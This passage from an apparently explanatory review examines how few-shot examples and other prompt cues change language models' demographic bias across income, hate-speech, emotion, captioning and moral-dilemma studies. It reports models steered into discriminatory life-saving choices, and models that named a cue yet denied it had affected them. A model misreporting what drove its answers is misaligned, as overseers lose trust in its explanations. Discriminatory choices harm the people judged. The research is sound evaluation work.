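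Group majority-label bias might explain why examples of women help. The model by default called 15% of women high earners, and a prompt in which half the women are high earners is evidence for a much higher rate. If so, making all eight women high earners should have raised the ratio further, but neither change of income did. The false answers may have confused the model about the task as well as about women. Hu and colleagues describe their income codes inconsistently, so it is unclear which of the table's last two rows refers to high incomes. A better test would compare real women who all have high incomes with real women who all have low ones.

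These experiments used only one set of women and one set of men. The women came from one of the two draws with unusually high ratios, so the starting difference between the sexes is probably exaggerated. The effect of switching the sex is more trustworthy, since everything else in the prompt stayed the same.

### The starting point matters

In all three lines of work, changing the people in the examples changed how a model treated groups, even though the instruction and the weights stayed the same. Predictions or records usually moved towards the rates that the examples showed for each group. Balanced examples helped GPT-3.5-turbo, helped Gemini 1.5 Pro only slightly, and coincided with a new gap in GPT-4o.

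Claude 3 Sonnet followed GPT-4o's pattern in the income study. Hu and colleagues found that its gap between men and women was 6 points with no examples, 11 with four balanced examples, and 14 with four examples of women. A gap in this test has a margin of error of nearly 9 points, so the first increase may be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement. GPT-4-turbo did improve on a different task, predicting whether credit card customers would miss a payment. Its gap fell from 30 points to 5 with balanced examples.

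Perhaps examples partly replace a model's default behavior. Almost any sensible set of examples would then reduce a large default gap, while a small one leaves little to improve and can easily get worse. This explanation would reconcile most of these results, but the researchers did not choose their models to test it.

A small gap without examples can also mean that the model can't do the task. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026), small base models without examples predicted incomes in the Adult data no better than chance and showed almost no racial gap. Examples made them more accurate and introduced a gap in every model. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy also rose, from 66% to 74% with balanced examples. A larger disparity still does more harm, but in such cases the fair-looking baseline was not a usable alternative.

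### Tests on newer models

GPT-3.5-turbo dates from 2023 and the three medical models from 2024, and newer models have replaced them. The sizes of their gaps are weak evidence about current systems. Even the direction of a gap can change between generations, as the test with Black and White applicants' names showed. A more useful question is whether examples still have this kind of influence.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the income test in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, with the same mixes of groups and labels but 16 examples instead of eight. Four of their models were newer, including GPT-5. The table gives their results for race, in percentage points. The random examples came from the data without adjustment, while the balanced ones had equal numbers from each racial group and each income level.

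| Model | Parity gap: none | Parity gap: random | Parity gap: balanced | Recall gap: none | Recall gap: random | Recall gap: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.3 | 14.1 | 17.4 | 21.9 | 18.9 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.3 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.5 | 12.2 | 16.3 | 33.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 14.9 | 13.0 | 16.3 | 16.5 | 13.9 | 6.9 |

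Examples clearly still matter, but whether balancing them helps now depends on the measure. In all four models, balanced examples left a larger parity gap than random ones but a smaller recall gap. The recall gap was seven or eight points smaller for GPT-5 and Qwen, three for DeepSeek and less than one for Gemini. For a high earner from the disadvantaged group, the balanced examples were usually better. However, they lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 83% without examples to 80%, and Qwen's from 82% to 75%. A likely reason is that half the people in the balanced examples were high earners, while most people in the census data are not.

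The supposed advantage of women-only examples did not replicate. On a balanced test set like the one Hu and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini's parity gap between the sexes was 3.5 points with balanced examples and 6.8 with women-only examples. On a test set with the natural proportions, the gaps were 13.2 and 16.9. Each figure averages only three runs, so these results are not good evidence that women-only examples are worse, but they give no reason to prefer them.

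The choice of test set also affects the result. Averaged over eight ways of choosing or altering the examples, the parity gap was 138% larger with natural proportions than with balanced ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that balanced tests make models look fairer than they are. But some of the increase arises because more men than women in the natural data have high incomes, so even a perfect model would have a parity gap. A perfect model would have no recall gap, and that gap was still 50% larger with natural proportions. The good results that Hu and colleagues obtained with balanced tests therefore probably overstate fairness in real use somewhat, but by less than the parity figures suggest.

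For medical images, the newer evidence is weaker. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, had models diagnose glaucoma from eye scans. They report a correlation of 0.67 between how unevenly groups appeared in the examples and how much accuracy differed between those groups. They conclude that the imbalance causes the unfairness. But the correlation comes from comparing gender, race and ethnicity with one another, so other differences between these categories could produce it. For the Qwen model, the accuracy gap was smallest for gender and largest for ethnicity even when the prompt had no examples. Within race and within ethnicity, the gap was smallest with the most unbalanced of the three sets of examples.

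Current image models still respond strongly to examples. When shown a picture of a peacock altered to have three legs, they tend to answer that it has two. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, gave models 16 examples of similar tasks, with a balanced mix of answers. The accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights rose by 27 points on altered images and by only 3 on ordinary ones. Versions with 4 and 8 billion weights improved less, and less selectively. The experiment did not involve demographic groups, and its examples made the answers more accurate. But it shows that examples can override a strong expectation from training, even in a large recent model, so there is little reason to assume that size or recency alone protects a model from a skewed set of examples.

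## Comparisons of ways to pick examples

People who write few-shot prompts rarely skew the examples on purpose. Several studies have compared the usual ways of picking examples with each other and with a prompt that has no examples, to measure how they affect disparities between demographic groups.

### The usual methods

Random selection draws examples by chance from a pool of labelled cases. Similarity selection turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and picks the cases whose embeddings are closest to the test question's, so each question gets its own examples. For Laura Brooks, this method would pick the past applicants whose records most resemble hers. Diversity selection sorts the pool into clusters and takes the most central case from each.

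Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model, and perplexity selection usually favours the most probable texts. A determinantal point process scores whole sets of examples, and sets that are both varied and relevant to the question score high. For two equally relevant examples with similarity s, the score is proportional to 1 − s², so two copies of the same example score zero.

None of these methods are based on which demographic group an example describes. Aguirre and colleagues added two methods that are. Own-group selection picks examples at random from the same group as the test case, and representative selection includes a set share of examples from each group, such as five women and five men.

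### Ten examples in three text tasks

Aguirre and colleagues tested 12 models from 2023 or earlier, with ten examples or none. In one task, the models had to name the occupation of the person described in each of 8,000 online biographies, half of them about women. In another, they had to label 8,000 tweets as happy or sad. Half the tweets were in African-American English and half in Standard American English, with dialect as a stand-in for race. In the third task, the models had to judge whether social media posts from the HateXplain dataset were offensive. The researchers grouped these posts by the race of the people they targeted, not of the people who wrote them.

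Aguirre and colleagues report that random examples improved performance, measured by F1 score, about 70% of the time and made fairness worse about 60% of the time. In their detailed results, each change occurred in 23 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, or 64%. Many of the models had been fair only because they could not do the task, so these results do not show a simple trade-off between performance and fairness.

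### Fairness through uniform failure

Without examples, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights almost never named the right occupation. Its F1 score was 2.1 out of 100, and it had no significant recall gap between women and men because it failed both alike. Ten random examples raised its F1 score to 76.0 and produced a recall gap of 16.6 points. This counts as a loss of fairness, although the model recognised far more people's occupations. Random examples widened the gap for eight models on the biographies, and five of those eight had scored below 12.5 without examples, the score expected from random guessing among eight occupations.

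UL2, a model with 20 billion weights, moved in the opposite direction. Without examples, it had an F1 score of 53.5 and a recall gap of 7.3 points on HateXplain. With diverse or own-group examples, the gap fell to zero, but the F1 score dropped to 44.4, just below the 45.2 of random guessing. A model that gave every post the same answer would also have no recall gap, and it would score 44.4 if that answer were right for 80% of the posts. A moderation tool that worked this way would pass the fairness test but could not tell which posts to remove.

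With diverse examples, an Alpaca model had an F1 score of about 2 on the biographies and no gender gap. When Aguirre and colleagues added each person's gender to the prompt, the F1 score rose to 80 and a gap of 19 points appeared. Because nearly all the earlier answers were wrong, this doesn't show that mentioning gender made a fair model unfair.

It is therefore better to count only the cases in which a model beat random guessing both with and without examples. Aguirre and colleagues' cut-offs leave 13 such comparisons. Random examples widened the gap in nine and narrowed it in four. If each comparison were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur 27% of the time, so this is weak evidence that examples generally do harm. Nearly all the harm was on HateXplain, where the gap grew by an average of 11 points. The gap grew by less than one point on the biographies and shrank slightly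 on the tweets.

### Reversals between models

Four models beat random guessing on HateXplain under every selection method. The table gives their largest recall gaps between racial groups, in percentage points.

| Model | None | Random | Similarity | Diversity | Own group | Representative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 15.3 | 26.0 | 22.0 | 30.4 | 17.4 | 20.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 14.4 | 19.5 | 26.2 | 19.2 | 17.9 | 21.4 |
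| Flan-UL2 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 14.4 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 17.4 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 6.5 | 28.9 | 34.8 | 50.8 | 6.7 | 18.5 |

For Flan-UL2, an instruction-tuned version of UL2, every method cut the gap by at least 11 points. Every method widened the gap for the other three models, though own-group examples barely did so for Llama 2. Similar examples gave Flan-UL2 its smallest gap and GPT-3.5-turbo its largest. An employer who chose a method because it worked well with one model could easily widen the gap with another.

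Aguirre and colleagues describe own-group selection as the least successful method for both performance and fairness. Their fairness averages support this only for the tweets, where the mean gap was 5.4 points with own-group examples and 2.3 to 3.3 with the other methods. On the other two datasets, the mean gap was smaller with own-group examples than with random or diverse ones. Three of the four models in the table also had their smallest gap with own-group examples. Averaged over all three datasets, the five methods differ by only about two points, which is too little to rank them.

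The results may also depend as much on the particular examples as on the method. Diversity and representative selection each used one fixed set of ten examples for every test text, so the gap of 50.8 points may reflect one unlucky set. Similarity selection already picked about 80% of its examples from the test case's own group, yet requiring all of them to come from that group often lowered performance drastically. If replacing a fifth of the examples can have such an effect, the remaining differences between methods are hard to interpret.

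### Sad women and sad men

Guo, Gao and colleagues (2026) claim in *The Silent Amplifier* that selecting examples can amplify a model's bias. They started with short sentences of the form "Alan feels" plus an emotion word, using names and pronouns associated with different genders and races. GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote these as longer, more natural sentences. The task is to label each of the 8,640 resulting sentences as anger, fear, joy or sadness, and the person's gender should not affect the label.

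The researchers tested eight models from the OPT, GPT-J, GPT-neo and Llama 2 families, ranging from 2.7 billion to 70 billion weights. They repeated each test with several random seeds and settled on 18 examples per prompt. One of their measures is the largest gap in recall between women and men across the four emotions. The table shows their results averaged over four models with up to 13 billion weights. The last column uses the results from each model's worst seed.

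| Selection method | Accuracy | Largest recall gap, mean over seeds | Largest recall gap, worst seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81% | 16 points | 36 points |
| Perplexity | 83% | 21 points | 31 points |
| Similarity | 87% | 16 points | 30 points |
| Determinantal point process | 90% | 13 points | 30 points |

Guo and colleagues conclude that high accuracy does not guarantee low bias. This is true of single runs, since every method produced some that were both accurate and biased. But the most accurate method also had the smallest average gap, so a developer would not have had to choose between accuracy and low bias on this task.

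The worst run used the OPT model with 6.7 billion weights and random examples. The table shows the recall for each emotion in that run and in a run without examples. A plus sign means the model did better on sentences about women.

| Emotion | Women, no examples | Men, no examples | Gap | Women, with examples | Men, with examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.55 | 0.87 | −0.32 | 0.66 | 0.57 | +0.09 |
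| Fear | 0.92 | 0.75 | +0.17 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Joy | 0.83 | 0.65 | +0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Sadness | 0.52 | 0.68 | −0.16 | 0.88 | 0.42 | +0.46 |

The examples raised recall on sad sentences about women by 36 points and lowered it on those about men by 26. Recall had been 16 points higher for men, and was now 46 points higher for women. In most of the new errors, the model labelled sadness as fear. It now gave that label to 54% of the sad sentences about men, compared with 8% of those about women.

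Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that examples strengthen spurious links, such as one between women and sadness. The figures for anger fit this reading less well. Without examples, the model recognised anger far more often in men, which matches the stereotype of the angry man. Adding examples removed this gap, along with the gaps for fear and joy. Across the four emotions, the average size of the gap fell from 21 points to 14, even in the run that best illustrates amplification.

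With each emotion counted equally, the gap in overall accuracy between women and men grew from about 3 points without examples to 14 with them. Without examples, the model did better on women for two emotions and on men for the other two, so the gaps nearly cancelled out. With examples, nothing offset the large gap for sadness.

The test was also small. With examples, the rates for sadness match 23 correct answers out of 26 for women and 10 out of 24 for men. The margin of error on that gap is about 23 points, so chance would rarely produce it in a single comparison. But this was the worst result from many seeds, several models and four emotions, and some extreme gaps will appear by chance among that many comparisons.

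### Average bias and the worst case

With random examples, the same OPT model's largest gap averaged 18 points over all seeds, not 47. To show amplification, Guo and colleagues compare such figures with those for prompts without examples. The maximum over seeds rose to varying degrees in the models they tested, but the averages did not consistently rise. In their chart of average changes, the scales for the recall gap and the gap in specific misclassifications run from zero downwards, which implies that examples left these gaps about the same or narrowed them. The average gap in overall accuracy rose or fell by roughly five points at most.

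The evidence that examples amplify bias therefore comes from the maximum gaps. Drawing new examples for each seed would raise these even if the average gap stayed the same. The experiment shows that examples make bias less predictable, but not that they make it worse on average.

The worst case still matters to an employer who uses one set of examples for every applicant, and it can be much worse than the average. When GPT-J was used to detect toxic comments after random examples, the accuracy gap between women and men averaged 10 points but reached 39 with the worst seed. Guo and colleagues therefore judge their remedy, ReBE, partly by how much it lowers the worst case.

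Choosing examples at random can easily produce the skewed link between group and label that researchers have created on purpose. Suppose a prompt has 18 random examples, the four emotions are equally common, and half the sentences are about women. About one prompt in seven will then have two or more sad sentences, all of them about the same gender.

### Similar examples and the pool they come from

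Selecting examples by similarity leaves less to chance, but it depends on the pool of examples. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) had six models that accept images write captions for photographs that each showed one person. The pool of captioned examples showed 538 men and 267 women. They counted an error when a caption gave the person the wrong gender, and compared error rates on 1,065 photographs of men and 1,065 of women.

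Without examples, Phi-3.5-vision made almost the same number of errors on photographs of women and men. With eight random examples, its error rate was 1.0 points higher for women. With examples chosen for their similarity to the test photograph, the difference was 2.3 to 2.4 points, slightly more than the 1.9 points when all eight examples showed men. This method picked mostly men because the pool contained mostly men. Drawing from a pool with equal numbers of women and men reduced the bias but did not always remove it, since the photographs most similar to the test photograph may still be mostly of one gender.

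These effects are small (2.4 points is about 25 photographs of women) and vary between models. For InternVL3.5 and MiniCPM, similar examples gave results within the normal variation of random ones, and Qwen3-VL's results hardly changed with either. But standard measures of caption quality would not have revealed the problem where it occurred. CLIPScore, for example, averaged between 25 and 35 and never varied by more than 0.67 across the sets of examples. A developer who tunes a prompt only for quality could therefore add a gender bias without any warning.

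Similar examples may also influence a model more strongly than random ones. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) varied the share of each group's examples that had favourable labels. When the examples were the nearest neighbours of the test case, raising a group's share led the model to select more of its members. With random examples, changing the share did not significantly affect selection rates. If this holds generally, choosing examples by similarity carries over any skew in the pool and gives it more influence than random selection would.

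The evidence from medical images is harder to use because the glaucoma study by Li and colleagues has inconsistent tables. The study reports that random, similar and clustered examples all reduced a Qwen model's average accuracy gap across gender, race and ethnicity, from 9.9 points to between 6.1 and 7.5, although similar examples widened the ethnicity gap from 13.2 to 15.0 points. But one table lists under random selection the same gender and race figures that another lists under similarity selection, so it isn't clear which method produced which result. In both versions, the gaps for gender and race were smaller with examples than without.

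A large enough pool of labelled examples also makes few-shot prompting less necessary. Aguirre and colleagues could search more than 180,000 labelled biographies for similar examples, and they point out that anyone with that many could train a model instead. On HateXplain, they trained a small classifier with a penalty for unequal recall. Its F1 score was 73.2, higher than that of any language model they tested, and its recall gap was 13.1 points, compared with 60 without the penalty.

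### Why balanced examples helped with incomes

Hu and colleagues found that examples narrowed the gap between women and men for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, which seems to contradict both of the larger comparisons. The choice of model can't fully explain the difference, because Aguirre and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo and found that its recall gap widened or narrowed depending on the task. Random examples widened the gap from 14.4 to 19.5 points on HateXplain, but narrowed it slightly on the other two datasets, from 12.6 to 11.2 points on the biographies and from 2.4 to 0.8 on the tweets.

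The size of the gap without examples better explains their effect. The results of Hu and colleagues fit the idea that examples partly replace a model's default behaviour, which shrinks large gaps but can widen small ones. The 13 usable comparisons from Aguirre and colleagues show a similar pattern. Random examples widened six of the seven gaps that were below 10 points without examples, while they widened three of the six larger gaps and narrowed the other three. On HateXplain, the gaps for five models ranged from 1 to 29 points without examples and from 16 to 32 with them.

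Some of this pattern would appear even if examples had no effect. An unusually small or large gap is often partly due to chance, so it tends to be closer to the average when measured again. This can't explain the average rise of 11 points on HateXplain, but it makes the starting gap look more important than it is. Repeating the test without examples on new texts would show how much of the change is due to chance.

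The role of the examples also differs between the tasks. In the income task, balanced examples contradict GPT-3.5-turbo's tendency to predict low incomes for women. In the emotion task, an ideal model would ignore gender, so random examples are more likely to introduce an accidental link between gender and emotion than to correct an existing one.

Xiang and colleagues found that the gender of the people in the examples affected captions and the choice between "his" and "her", but not answers to questions about images, where the gap changed by at most 1.8 points. They concluded that examples affect gender bias only when the answer itself contains gendered language. The income experiments are evidence against this as a general rule, because the examples changed the gap even though the answers contained no gendered language.

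Hu and colleagues also controlled the mix of sexes and incomes in their examples, whereas random selection controls neither. Balancing the groups alone does not seem to be enough. On HateXplain, the average recall gap over all 12 models was 17.8 points with representative examples, 21.1 with random examples and 13.4 with none. Representative selection did not balance the labels, so the comparison doesn't show what balancing both groups and labels would have done.

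Finally, the studies measured different things. Hu and colleagues mainly compared parity. Li and colleagues repeated their income test and found that choosing recall instead of parity can reverse the conclusion about balanced examples. Guo and colleagues based their claim on the worst seed, but their average results mostly agree with the income results. In both cases, examples did not clearly increase the average recall or parity gap of models that started with a large one. The HateXplain results still disagree, since examples widened the gap for three of the four models that could do the task under every method. Neither the size of the starting gap nor the choice of measure fully explains this difference.

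## Paired audits of recent models

Comparing a model's choices with and without examples can show that the examples changed them, but not whether opposite examples would have pushed them the other way. Blandfort and colleagues tested examples skewed in each direction on five models: GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B. They ran each model with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning made the skewed examples much more influential.

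### One baseline and two opposite pushes

In their main task, the model must choose which of two groups to save from death, such as three men or five women. Each group has one to ten people, and the two groups differ in gender, age, wealth, nationality or handedness. The researchers asked about each combination of group sizes eight times, four times in each order.

Every question comes in three versions. The baseline contains only the question, and each of the other two adds a cue that favours one of the groups. The two cues differ only in which group they favour. There are seven kinds of cue.

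| Cue | What it adds to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Emotional appeal | The user would be really happy if the model favoured the group. |
| User preference | The user would personally prefer to save the group. |
| Survey | People in a recent survey preferred saving the group. |
| Hearsay | The user thinks they heard that people tend to prefer saving the group. |
| Appeal to virtue | A helpful and thoughtful assistant would favour the group. |
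| Role-play | The model is a member of the group. |
| Few-shot | Three earlier answers choose the group although it has fewer people. |

The few-shot examples look like earlier turns of the same conversation, as if the model had already answered three such questions.

The second task comes from BBQ, a benchmark that tests for stereotypes with short scenes. In one, a grandson and his grandmother try to book a cab by phone, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable using the phone. The scene doesn't contain the answer. Blandfort and colleagues used only the questions about age and socioeconomic status, because the other categories have more than two groups. The few-shot cue is three questions, all answered with the same group.

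They also tested everyday moral dilemmas, where the cues favour a value such as honesty instead of a group of people.

### From choice rates to steerability

Blandfort and colleagues measure each push by how much it changes the log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model chooses a group, and call this change steerability. They add 0.5 to each count so that the log odds are defined even when the model never chooses one of the groups.

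```
odds(B) = (answers choosing B + 0.5) / (answers choosing A + 0.5)
odds(A) = 1 / odds(B)

Steerability towards B = ln odds(B) with the cue for B - ln odds(B) at baseline
Steerability towards A = ln odds(A) with the cue for A - ln odds(A) at baseline
Asymmetry              = steerability towards B - steerability towards A
```

In an invented case, a model answers 100 questions under each of three prompts. It chooses group B 50 times at baseline, 80 times after examples that favour B, and 40 times after examples that favour A.

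```
Steerability towards B = ln(80.5/20.5) - ln(50.5/50.5) = 1.37
Steerability towards A = ln(60.5/40.5) - ln(50.5/50.5) = 0.40
Asymmetry              = 1.37 - 0.40 = 0.97
```

The baseline looks perfectly neutral, but examples favouring B move the model 30 points, while examples favouring A move it only 10. Negative steerability would mean that a cue made the model choose the favoured group less often.

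Among the cases with a neutral baseline, 44% in the life-saving task and 39% on BBQ had a significant hidden asymmetry. For instance, Grok without reasoning chose to save men and women about equally often, and telling it that it was a man changed nothing. But when told that it was a woman, it chose to save the women 99% of the time.

Log odds give extra weight to changes near 0% or 100%. With 100 answers, a rise from 90% to 98% adds about 1.5 to the log odds, more than the rise from 50% to 80% in the invented case. A few changes near the extremes can therefore dominate an average, so it helps to look at the percentage points as well.

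### How far examples moved the choices

Across all seven cues, the average shift was 15.0 percentage points in the life-saving task and 17.7 on BBQ, compared with noise floors of 1.1 and 1.7 points. The researchers reran only the baselines without reasoning, so the noise with reasoning is unknown, but it would have to be many times larger to explain these shifts.

These averages cover all the cues, and few-shot examples had a stronger effect than most. The table averages over models, with and without reasoning.

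| Measure | Life-saving, few-shot | Life-saving, all cues | BBQ, few-shot | BBQ, all cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability, ignoring direction | 1.51 | 1.09 | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| Conditions with a significant shift | 78% | 68% | 72% | 68% |
| Significant shifts that backfired | 9% | 18% | 0% | 12% |

In the life-saving task, examples shifted choices by an average of 21.1 points, more than any other cue, while hearsay shifted them by 6.7. But role-play had the same steerability as examples in that task, and on BBQ, emotional appeals and appeals to virtue came close to examples.

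The 21.1 points probably overstate the effect of the skew, because the baseline contains no examples. At baseline, GPT-5.2 without reasoning chose rich people over poor people 15% of the time. It chose them 48% of the time after examples favouring the rich and 40% after examples favouring the poor. Adding either set of examples raised that rate by 25 to 33 points, while switching between the sets changed it by only eight.

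One possible reason is that the three examples fit two rules, one based on wealth and one on group size. The favoured group always has fewer people, so the model might infer that it should save the smaller group. In the test questions, the smaller group is rich as often as it is poor, so a model following the size rule would choose the rich about half the time under either set of examples. A model that saved the larger group would do the same, so the choice rates alone can't show which rule GPT-5.2 followed. Varying whether the favoured group is larger or smaller in the examples would separate the rules, and a baseline with balanced examples would separate the effect of the skew from that of the format.

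### Stronger effects with reasoning

With reasoning, few-shot steerability was 223% higher in the life-saving task and 251% higher on BBQ. There was no similar increase in the influence of users' stated wishes and emotional appeals.

If these percentages refer to the same averages as the table, few-shot steerability in the life-saving task rose from about 0.7 to about 2.3. A model that starts at 50% would then choose the favoured group 91% of the time instead of 67%. The shift in percentage points would be about 2.4 times as large, which is a big increase but smaller than 223% suggests.

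The increase also varied between models. GPT-5.2's few-shot steerability in the life-saving task rose only from 0.40 to 0.57, and the examples had little or no effect for gender, nationality and wealth. Their effect was strongest for handedness, where they moved the choice rate by about 25 points in either direction from a baseline of 50%. The share of GPT-5.2's significant shifts after examples that backfired fell from 40% without reasoning to zero with it.

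The first version of the paper, *Moral Preferences of LLMs Under Directed Contextual Influence*, concluded that reasoning reduces average sensitivity to cues. That version covered only the life-saving task, and in the later results on BBQ, reasoning mostly increases it. The table shows average steerability over all seven cues, again ignoring direction. For Llama, "reasoning" means an instruction to think step by step.

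| Model | Life-saving, no reasoning | Life-saving, reasoning | BBQ, no reasoning | BBQ, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.42 | 1.46 | 1.00 | 1.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.22 | 0.85 | 0.35 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.88 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.56 | 1.11 | 0.86 | 1.24 |

Reasoning therefore doesn't protect models from cues in general. It changes which cues they respond to, and examples are among those that gain.

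### Looking for a hidden rule

The models' reasoning text suggests why. Blandfort and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort these texts by how they treated the cue. In the few-shot condition of the life-saving task, models mostly either decided to follow the examples or didn't mention them. The typical effect was strong when they decided to follow the examples and zero when they didn't mention them.

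Models that followed the examples often tried to work out the rule behind them. Grok identified that the earlier answers favoured right-handed people, considered whether each right-handed person might count for more, and chose to save one right-handed person over ten left-handed people. DeepSeek chose one rich person over ten poor people after inferring that "the system is prioritizing saving rich people over poor people".

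This resembles the Bayesian account, except that the model draws the inference in words. Without any cue, models with reasoning saved the larger group 97% of the time. If they assigned the same probability to others' answers, three answers in a row that save the smaller group would have a probability of about 0.03³, or one in 37,000. Almost any rule that favours the chosen group would explain those answers better.

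Other research supports the idea that models combine examples into a rule. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) traced the influence of few-shot examples inside models. It found that the rule came from relations across the examples and that its direct effect was concentrated at the examples' labels. The everyday dilemmas also fit this explanation. Their examples always favour a value that the answer options do not name, which makes the rule harder to find, and they had a weaker effect than the examples in the life-saving task.

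Models can also infer the wrong rule from the examples. In some of the questions about gender, they inferred that they should save fewer people, regardless of gender. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models were worse than other models at working out hidden rules. A reasoning model may therefore be more likely to act on a pattern in the examples but no better at identifying the one the user intended.

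A model's stated reasons are not proof of what caused its answer. In a follow-up test of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek without reasoning, Blandfort and colleagues asked the models after each choice whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them. In the conditions where a cue had significantly backfired, 78% of the time the models identified the cue but denied that it had affected them. Nearly all of these cases came from GPT-5.2.

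The researchers see this as a conflict between models' statements and their behavior, but many of the denials may be correct. If a cue shifts a choice rate by 15 points, most of the individual choices could have been the same without it, and the test can't show which ones changed.

### When following the examples is a mistake

A model that follows three consistent examples may only be doing what few-shot prompts are meant to make it do, and some tasks are impossible without following examples. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), models had to work out from examples which arithmetic operation a symbol stood for. They did well with examples and no better than chance without them. Even in this task, following every example would be a mistake, because a single corrupted one sometimes led models to the wrong operation.

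Following a pattern in the examples is an error mainly when something other than the examples determines the answer. The examples in the screening prompt show only men qualifying, but the instruction already accounts for every answer, so a model that starts using gender is wrong.

*Pattern over Pixels* (2026) tested how models read the layout of web page elements from screenshots in which one element visibly differed from the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated that an altered card was about 118% of the normal width, close to the true 120%, but answered 100% because that fitted the pattern. Longer reasoning was associated with less of this bias, so reasoning does not always make models more likely to follow a pattern.

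Correct examples can mislead in a similar way. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a model that saw a correct worked solution to a problem about splitting the digits 1 to 8 into two numbers. It then applied the same method to a problem about divisibility by 22 because both problems mentioned the digits 1 to 8. The second problem needed a different method.

The life-saving task is harder to judge because the model is asked only which option it would prefer. No fact determines the answer, and the examples are the only sign of what the user wants. Choosing one rich person over ten poor people is then a reasonable way to follow the prompt, and any objection to it has to be ethical. Blandfort and colleagues leave open how far a model should adapt to a user at the expense of fairness.

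However, respect for the user's wishes can't fully justify this behaviour. With reasoning, models became more responsive to a preference implied by examples but not to one the user stated openly. If they were simply following the user's wishes, the open statement should have gained at least as much influence. Treating examples as defining the task, and a stated wish as only an opinion about it, may make sense for a puzzle, but it's a poor reason to let examples secure a discriminatory choice that a direct request would not.

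Whether the pattern could be an accident also matters. A recruiter's last eight decisions can all be correct and still link gender and outcome by chance, which is no reason for a model to abandon the rule in the instruction. In the life-saving task, three example answers that each save fewer people look deliberate. They are closer to a set of false answers than to an accidental skew, so the 223% increase may not apply to ordinary prompts with correct examples. The BBQ examples are less extreme because the scenes support neither answer, but that also leaves the model little besides the examples on which to base its answer.

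### The missing option to decline

BBQ normally offers a third answer, "unknown", which is correct when a scene contains too little information. Blandfort and colleagues removed it so that the model had to choose a group. This shows which way a model leans, but it also leaves the model with no justified answer. If "unknown" were restored, a model might choose it however skewed the examples were, or the examples might lead it to name a group anyway. Naming a group would be a clear error and much stronger evidence of harm.

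Forced choice also loses information when a model doesn't give a valid answer. Qwen with reasoning gave invalid answers only when the prompt contained skewed examples, and much more often when the examples favoured some groups than others. The rate was 14.6% after examples favouring the poor and 61.3% after examples favouring the rich. The researchers discarded these answers. If every remaining answer in the latter case chose the rich, the reported rate would be 100%, even though Qwen chose them in only 39% of all attempts. Steerability for this model thus reflects only its valid answers, which may differ a lot from how it would treat people in practice.

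The question format can also hide a preference. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) points out that in a yes-or-no question, the verdict, the answer word and its printed position all coincide, so reversing the question can't separate them. Blandfort and colleagues avoid much of this problem by labelling the options A and B and swapping the groups between them. But a model that always chose option A would then pick each group half the time, so it would seem neutral and impossible to steer even if it preferred one group.

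Finally, the life-saving task is artificial, and DeepSeek sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the question might be a test. A small pilot used more realistic prompts, in which GPT-5.2 without reasoning decided which of two groups of visa applicants to process first. It chose applicants affiliated with a Christian parish 89% of the time. When the prompt mentioned that the office had typically put this group first, the model chose them only 11% of the time. When the prompt instead said that the office had typically put applicants from an Islamic centre first, it chose the Christian group 98% of the time. These prompts described past practice and did not include worked examples, but the result shows that a model can respond strongly to precedent by going against it.

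### Reasoning without examples

*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) also compared models with and without reasoning, but its prompts contained no examples. Its results can therefore show how reasoning affects the bias a model already has, but not how it affects the influence of examples.

One paired audit tested three open 32-billion-parameter models on descriptions of real people, asking about income, reoffending or missed credit card payments. Each description came in two versions that differed only in sex or race. The models gave different answers to the two versions in 1.7% of 41,404 pairs without reasoning and 8.6% with reasoning. Reasoning removed 620 of these differences and created 3,508 new ones.

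The fivefold rise in the overall rate is a more useful result than the ratio of almost six to one, which makes reasoning look worse than it is. Only 688 pairs had different answers before reasoning, and reasoning removed 90% of those differences. It created a difference in 8.6% of the other pairs. Pan and colleagues show that even randomly changing answers would create more differences than it removed, because so few pairs differed at the start.

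It's less clear how much of this rise comes from sex and race. Pan and colleagues rule out random sampling, since the models always chose the most probable next word. But changing even an irrelevant word can alter a long chain of reasoning. The new differences were also split fairly evenly, with 1,638 in one direction and 1,870 in the other. The gap between groups in overall answers grew in some settings and shrank in others. QwQ-32B's predictions of reoffending were an exception. In 269 of its 351 new differences, the model predicted reoffending only for the non-White version of the person. Changing an irrelevant detail in the same descriptions would show how much of the remaining effect is general instability.

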